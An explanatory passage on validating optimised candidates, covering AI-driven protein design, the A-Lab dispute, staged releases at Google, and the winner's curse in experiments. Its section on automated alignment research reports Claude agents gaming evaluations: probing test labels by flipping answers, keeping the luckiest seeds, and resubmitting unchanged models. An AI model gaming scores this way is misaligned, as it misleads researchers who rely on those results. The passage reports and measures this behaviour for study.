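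Laboratory tests also reveal failures that these scores were not designed to predict. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* collected 614 designed proteins from 11 studies. These proteins only had to fold correctly on their own, and 269 met all the experimental criteria. Of those that failed, 65% were insoluble or clumped together, and 16% failed because they were produced poorly.

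### A 2026 campaign with two outside laboratories

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's models by an Anthropic researcher. Two Claude models chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran open-source design tools and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. People chose the targets and wrote a detailed protocol, but made no design decisions during the campaigns. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing each design's model, campaign or rank, and without seeing each other's data.

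Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. This count excludes 120 designs for a target that clumped together and gave no usable readings. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 25%. Success varied widely by target, from 72 of 90 designs for the protein TREM2 to none of 90 for maltose-binding protein.

The laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71. Their methods differed, which helped expose false signals. In one laboratory, for example, the readings from a design for a Nipah virus protein passed the quality check, but the signal rose and fell in square steps that also appeared with an unrelated protein. Shanehsazzadeah attributes the steps to a change in the liquid's optical properties and counts the design as a failure.

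The final labels were less independent than the measurements. Anthropic combined the two laboratories' results using a rule it wrote after both had reported, and decided 14 difficult cases individually. This had little effect on the total, since one laboratory's verdicts alone give 336 binders. It mattered more for single targets, such as TREM2, where the count falls from 72 to 65.

For one target, RBX1, the campaign also had a good baseline, because the company had the winning design from an earlier public competition remade and measured on the same plate. Claude's best binder reached half of its maximum binding at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the competition winner (a lower number means tighter binding). Because 3.9 is the best result from 90 designs, it probably overstates the binder's strength somewhat, but selection is unlikely to explain all of the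 elevenfold difference.

The computed scores were useful but far from sufficient. Within targets, their average precision was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Seven other predictors, which the campaigns had not used for ranking, reached 0.57 on the same designs. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected if selecting designs by a score makes that score less able to tell them apart. The scores also did not clearly predict the failures, since the median score was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for two successful ones.

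A binder often has to do more than bind its target. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams designed binders for engineered immune cells, and a design passed if the cells multiplied in response to the target. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) passed, and teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

### How many designs to test

If each design has a chance p of working and the results are independent, the chance that all n designs fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 90% chance of at least one success, this has to be no more than 0.1. Taking logarithms gives

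n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.10, n = −2.303 / −0.105 = 21.9, so the team needs 22 designs.

| Success rate per design | Designs for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 27% | 8 |
| 50% | 4 |

The number of designs to test depends heavily on p, the chance that any one design works. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* reports success rates of 10 to 100% for its design software. For a 90% chance of finding at least one working design, a laboratory would need to test 22 designs at the lowest rate and one at the highest.

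An average success rate over many targets makes the formula too optimistic, because designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. In the Claude campaigns, across 41 rankings, 44% of the top-five designs bound. If each design had an independent 44% chance of binding, testing five would find a binder about 94% of the time, but it did so for only 27 of the 41 rankings, or 66%. For one difficult target, where 3 of 90 designs bound, a team would need to test 68 designs for a 90% chance of finding a binder, not the 8 calculated from the overall rate of 27%.

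If all 22 designs fail, the team can conclude only that the success rate for that target is probably below about 13%, the 95% upper limit. A single success also needs checking. If the assay wrongly reports binding for 2% of designs that do not bind, a set of 22 non-binding designs has a 36% chance of producing at least one false success. Testing the apparent successes again with newly made protein would remove most of these errors.

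### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The laboratory, called the A-Lab, worked in a loop:

1. Software proposed a recipe for a compound that calculations had predicted to be stable.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded how the product scattered X-rays.
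3. Machine-learning software identified the compounds in the product from the X-ray pattern and estimated how much of each there was.
4. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software could propose another recipe.

The X-ray patterns were real measurements, but they had to be interpreted to identify a compound. The A-Lab's software compared each pattern with the one expected from the target's calculated structure. The calculations that had put the compound on the target list were therefore also used to recognise it, and the software's result determined whether the search continued.

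In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the automated fits to the X-ray data were poor, and about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered, already known versions of the predicted compounds.

Disorder is easy to miss in X-ray diffraction data. A calculation may predict a crystal in which atoms of two metals alternate in fixed positions, but in the real sample the two metals may share those positions at random, which makes it a different and perhaps long-known material. The strongest peaks can be almost the same for both structures, while the ordered crystal has a few additional weak peaks. Software that considers only the ordered structure can report a good match even when the weak peaks are missing.

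Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the automated system, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defence applies more to the robots and planning software than to the claim to have made new compounds, which depends on identifying the products correctly.

A crystallographer who didn't know the targets could have interpreted the same patterns more independently. The team could have mixed in samples of known compounds, both ordered and disordered, to measure how often the software and the crystallographer confused them. For the most important samples, the team could also have used a second technique that better reveals how the atoms are ordered, such as electron diffraction.

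## Releasing the candidate in stages and measuring its effect

A candidate that has passed every earlier check can still fail in live use, where there are cases the tests didn't cover and other software reacts to what the candidate does. In a staged release, the team gradually increases the amount of real work the candidate handles, so that an early failure affects few users and is easy to undo.

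For the scheduling rule, the stages might be as follows. A cluster here is a group of machines that share one scheduler.

| Stage | What the team measures | What stops the release | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the new rule sees live jobs, but the old rule decides | Crashes, decision time, how often the rules disagree | Any crash or impossible choice | Switch off the new rule, which has placed no jobs |
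| Small share: the new rule runs 1% of clusters | Failed, dropped and delayed jobs | More failures than a limit set beforehand | Switch those clusters back and rerun the failed jobs |
| Random comparison: half of a larger group of clusters gets the new rule | Wasted capacity in both halves | Harm at any time, or no gain at the planned end | Switch the half back |
| Expansion, in steps, to most clusters | The same, plus problems of scale such as overloaded networks | New failures at any step | Return to the previous step |
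| Holdback: a random 5% of clusters keep the old rule for some months | Whether the gain lasts | The gain disappears | Reinstate the old rule, which the team has kept in working order |

A shadow run shows where the new rule would place jobs, but not how those placements would affect the cluster. Once the new rule would have placed one job differently, its later choices are based on a cluster state that its own placements would not have produced.

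The team can calculate a failure limit for the small-share stage from the normal failure rate. Suppose 0.5% of jobs normally fail and 10,000 jobs run under the new rule, so the team expects about 50 failures. If jobs fail independently and the release stops at 75 failures, a harmless rule will almost never trigger the stop, while a rule that doubles the failure rate will trigger it more than 99% of the time. A rule that raises failures by a fifth will usually stay below that limit, so the team has to look for the increase in the larger random comparison.

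The team should watch for harm continuously but judge the gain only at the planned end, because repeatedly checking for a gain raises the chance of finding one that isn't real. It should also practise the rollback before the release, because restoring the old code leaves the data as it is. For example, if a new database version writes records in a format that the old version can't read, switching back may make things worse.

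### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Suppose wasted capacity falls from 10.0% in November to 9.0% in December, after the new rule goes live in some clusters. The team might credit the rule with a full percentage point. But in clusters that kept the old rule, waste also fell, from 10.1% to 9.4%, perhaps because customers ran smaller jobs in December. Subtracting that change leaves

(10.0 − 9.0) − (10.1 − 9.4) = 0.3 points.

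New machines, other software releases and holidays can produce such changes. Timing can too, because teams often release a fix after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway.

A comparison group removes these effects only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the new rule. If engineers give the rule to the most wasteful clusters, some of them will improve anyway because they were wasteful by chance. Random assignment prevents this selection.

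The team also has to choose whether to randomise jobs or whole clusters. If the new rule places half of the jobs in a cluster and the old rule places the rest, the two sets of jobs compete for the same machines. A new rule that takes the best machines would leave worse ones for the old rule, which would inflate the measured difference between them. That part of the advantage would vanish once the new rule placed every job. Randomising whole clusters mostly avoids this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

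### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. When a machine runs out of memory, it can't take more jobs, so any free processing capacity is "stranded". Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to reduce this waste, starting from the rule already in production.

Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

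−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores, among other objectives. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c = m, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources in proportion. For example, a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory gets a score of −3.0 on a machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free. On a machine with 8 processors and 128 GB free, the score is about −4.9.

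During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of jobs and capacity across Google's machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the evolved rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. They report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

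The 0.7% figure comes from Google. Novikov and colleagues do not describe the method of measurement, a control group, a holdback or an uncertainty range. They do not give the simulator's prediction either, so readers can't compare it with the live result. The live measurement is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the simulator, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of the 0.7% came from the rule rather than from other changes in the fleet.

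A well-designed randomised test can detect such a small gain. Suppose stranded capacity varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.7 points with 80% power would then take about 128 clusters in each group. If the team instead compares the randomised groups on each cluster's change from the month before, and those changes have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, about nine clusters per group are enough.

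The rollout was safer because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. It can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on an unsuitable machine. Novikov and colleagues also preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a rule of a few lines.

### Rollbacks and savings in Google's ECO

Google has published more about the failures of another system, which edits existing C++ code to make it run faster. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe the path of an edit:

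1. A profiler samples programs running across Google's fleet to find functions that use a lot of computing time.
2. ECO looks among them for code that resembles known inefficiencies, and an LLM writes an edit.
3. Automated tests run on all the code that the edit affects, and the LLM checks its own work against a list of common errors.
4. The engineers who own the code accept or reject the edit.
5. Services adopt accepted edits gradually. Monitoring tools automatically roll back changes that cause regressions, and the profiler tracks the effect on computing time.

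More than 6,400 edits have reached production, and fewer than 0.5% were later reverted. Lin and colleagues describe three types of edit in detail. One removes unnecessary copies of data, another removes repeated lookups in a map (a table of keys and values), and the third reserves memory for a list in advance instead of enlarging it repeatedly.

| Outcome | Unnecessary copies | Repeated lookups | Memory reservation |
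|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Failed validation | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Accepted and kept | 47% | 15% | 57% |
| Accepted, later reverted | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |

The percentages in the last row are shares of all generated edits, including those that never reached production. The figures imply that 15 of the about 4,835 edits that reached production were reverted, or 0.3%. For repeated lookups, 2 of about 220 were reverted, or 0.9%, though two cases are too few for a reliable rate.

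The low reversion rate depends heavily on the earlier checks. Reviewers rejected about 41% of the edits that reached them, some for style. They also made mistakes. One replaced a correct edit with a solution that greatly increased processor use and had to be reverted. When a reviewer changes an edit, the result is a new candidate and needs to go through the performance checks again.

A reversion rate also misses edits that do nothing, because an edit that leaves speed unchanged triggers no alarm and stays in the code. The 99.5% of edits that caused no rollback can therefore include some that didn't help.

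Lin and colleagues estimate savings by comparing an edit's spread through the fleet with changes in the profiler's measurements. They describe no randomised comparison in the main text. Because services update at different times, a coincidence in one service is unlikely to recur in all of them. But a new version of a program usually contains many other changes, any of which could explain a saving.

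The total is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues put the savings at several hundred thousand "normalised cores", a standard unit of processing capacity, over one year. Their figures for the three types in the table add up to more, about 1.07 million, possibly because they cover a longer period.

Google has published less about more recent deployments of AlphaEvolve. In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, which cut write amplification (the amount of data written to storage relative to the original request) by 20%. They report no control group, uncertainty range or rollback rate.

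### The winner's curse in live experiments

The winner's curse affects even a perfectly randomised comparison if the company uses the result to decide whether to launch the change. The correction is the same as for a search winner, except that s is now the spread of true effects among the changes the company tests, and e is the standard error of the experiment.

Suppose a change shows a gain of 1.0% with a standard error of 0.5%. The usual 95% interval, from 0.02% to 1.98%, lies just above zero. Suppose also that the company's past changes had true effects centred on zero with a spread of 0.5%. This "prior" describes what the company could expect before seeing the result. The best estimate is then

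1.0 × s²/(s² + e²) = 1.0 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5%.

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from −0.2% to 1.2%. The change has about a 92% chance of being an improvement, but only an 8% chance of being worth the full 1.0%. The answer depends on the prior and on the size of the experiment:

| Spread of true effects | Estimate with a standard error of 0.5% | Estimate with a standard error of 0.25% |
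|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.94% |

*Overcoming the Winner's Curse* proves that such estimates are right on average for launched changes if the prior is correct. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which can estimate the prior from many experiments together, much as an engineer can estimate s from a search's records. The data must include failed experiments, because the launched ones alone would make the company's ideas look much better than they are.

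The errors accumulate when a company adds up the gains from its successful experiments. If it runs 100 experiments like the one above and launches every change with a measured gain above 0.98%, it will launch about eight. Their measured gains will total about 10.8%, twice their real total of about 5.4%. Lee and Shen studied this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* (2018). According to *MUSE* (2025), they examined how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the total and proposed estimators that correct for it.

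The expected excess has a simple form. If a change has a true effect a, and the company launches it when its measured effect exceeds c, it adds an average of

e·φ((c − a)/e)

to the overstatement, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a = 0, c = 0.98% and e = 0.5%, this is 0.029%. One hundred useless changes would therefore produce a reported total gain of about 2.9%, from two or three launches. The excess is largest for changes whose true effect is close to the threshold. It nearly vanishes for changes that are clearly good or clearly bad, because chance seldom affects whether they launch.

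A correction isn't always worthwhile. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments with two versions and 20 to 100 participants, and found that the best method depended on the purpose:

- To choose a version, the company should use all the data and pick the higher average. Correcting the estimate does not improve the choice.
- To predict how the chosen version will perform when the two are similar, cross-fitting has the least bias. It picks a winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.
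- When one version is far ahead, the uncorrected average works best, because there is little bias to remove and a correction adds noise.

"Far ahead" in these simulations meant a difference of 0.8 times the standard deviation between participants, which is about four standard errors with 100 participants. Online experiments can have millions of participants, so a much smaller difference may be just as clear. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is therefore a better guide than the difference itself.

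The added noise can matter when the new version has to beat an established one. Berman and colleagues point out that a correction can widen the interval so much that the company can no longer say with confidence that the new version is better. The noise matters less when the company is choosing between close versions. If two versions truly differ by 0.2% and the standard error of the difference is 0.5%, the company will pick the worse one about 34% of the time but lose only 0.07% on average.

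Eppo, which sells software for holdback experiments, lists the winner's curse among the reasons why the gains measured in separate experiments add up to more than the combined effect of the launched changes. A holdback can measure that combined effect directly, without a statistical correction. If a random 5% of users keep the old versions of everything launched in a quarter, the effect can be estimated by comparing later data from them with later data from the other 95%. The comparison should exclude data from the original experiments, because those data determined which changes launched.

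Small holdbacks give imprecise estimates of the candidate's effect. For the same total number of users, the standard error is about 2.3 times as large with a 5–95 split as with an even one, so the 5–95 split needs more than five times as many users in total for the same precision. Enlarging the holdback would make the estimate more precise, but more people would miss any improvement.

### Automated alignment research

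A team can also try a candidate under production conditions before any user sees it. Anthropic did this in a study of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The task was to train a strong language model using only the often mistaken answers of a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

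(trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, training on correct answers gives 80%, and the new method gives 75%, the result is 15/20 = 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested training methods for five days, a combined 800 hours. Their best method scored 0.97 on data about which of two chat replies people prefer. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after tuning four existing methods for seven days.

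The score of 0.97 is a fitness score, because the agents could submit predictions to the test server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "a validation set". Some agents trained many models with different random seeds, kept the luckiest and built the next generation on it. Others worked out the correct answer to a yes/no question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose or fell. Anthropic disqualified the exploits it detected.

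On new tasks, the best method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. These scores may also be slightly too high because Wen and colleagues could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks, though not the method itself.

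In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 in the search. So the trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have worked. It also doesn't show that the tested method is useless, because the researchers tried only one simple way of getting the model's own preferences, and those preferences were too weak to correct the training labels.

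A follow-up in August 2026 better separated the benchmarks used for the search from those used for testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents raised a combined score on three to five benchmarks but never saw another benchmark held out for testing. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours.

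Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it served as a selection set. The final test was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The chosen methods improved the audit results for almost every behaviour and conversation length. In a separate experiment, the agents optimised only one benchmark, and the gains did not generalise.

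The agents also tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

The trial closest to production provides weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that closed 65% of an early Claude Opus 4.8's gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the search optimised the Petri score, and 65% was the best result from more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Neither study measured the effect on people using a released model.

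### What deployment measurement cannot do

Live measurement happens late, so by the time a holdback shows that a gain was false, the team has already done the work of releasing the new version and other software may depend on it.

Rare harms can go undetected through every stage. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 1% of them go to the new version, and that version corrupts one request in 100,000. The team should expect one corrupted request every ten days. It would have to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of at least one, and somebody would still have to notice it. After full release, the same fault would corrupt about ten requests a day.

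Randomisation removes systematic differences at the start of a test, but later events can create new ones. If another team tests a feature only in the clusters with the new scheduling rule, the comparison measures both changes together. This can also happen in a holdback when new features work only with the new version. The team should record what else changes in each group and, where possible, randomise other tests separately.

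A candidate needs an independent check before live use when a failure would do serious or irreversible harm, or when nobody would notice the failure in time to stop the release. For example, a program that removes duplicate customer records could delete the wrong ones without raising any error count. It should first be tested on a copy of the database, with a separately written check of every deletion. The team should also confirm that they can restore the records from a backup before the program runs on the live system.
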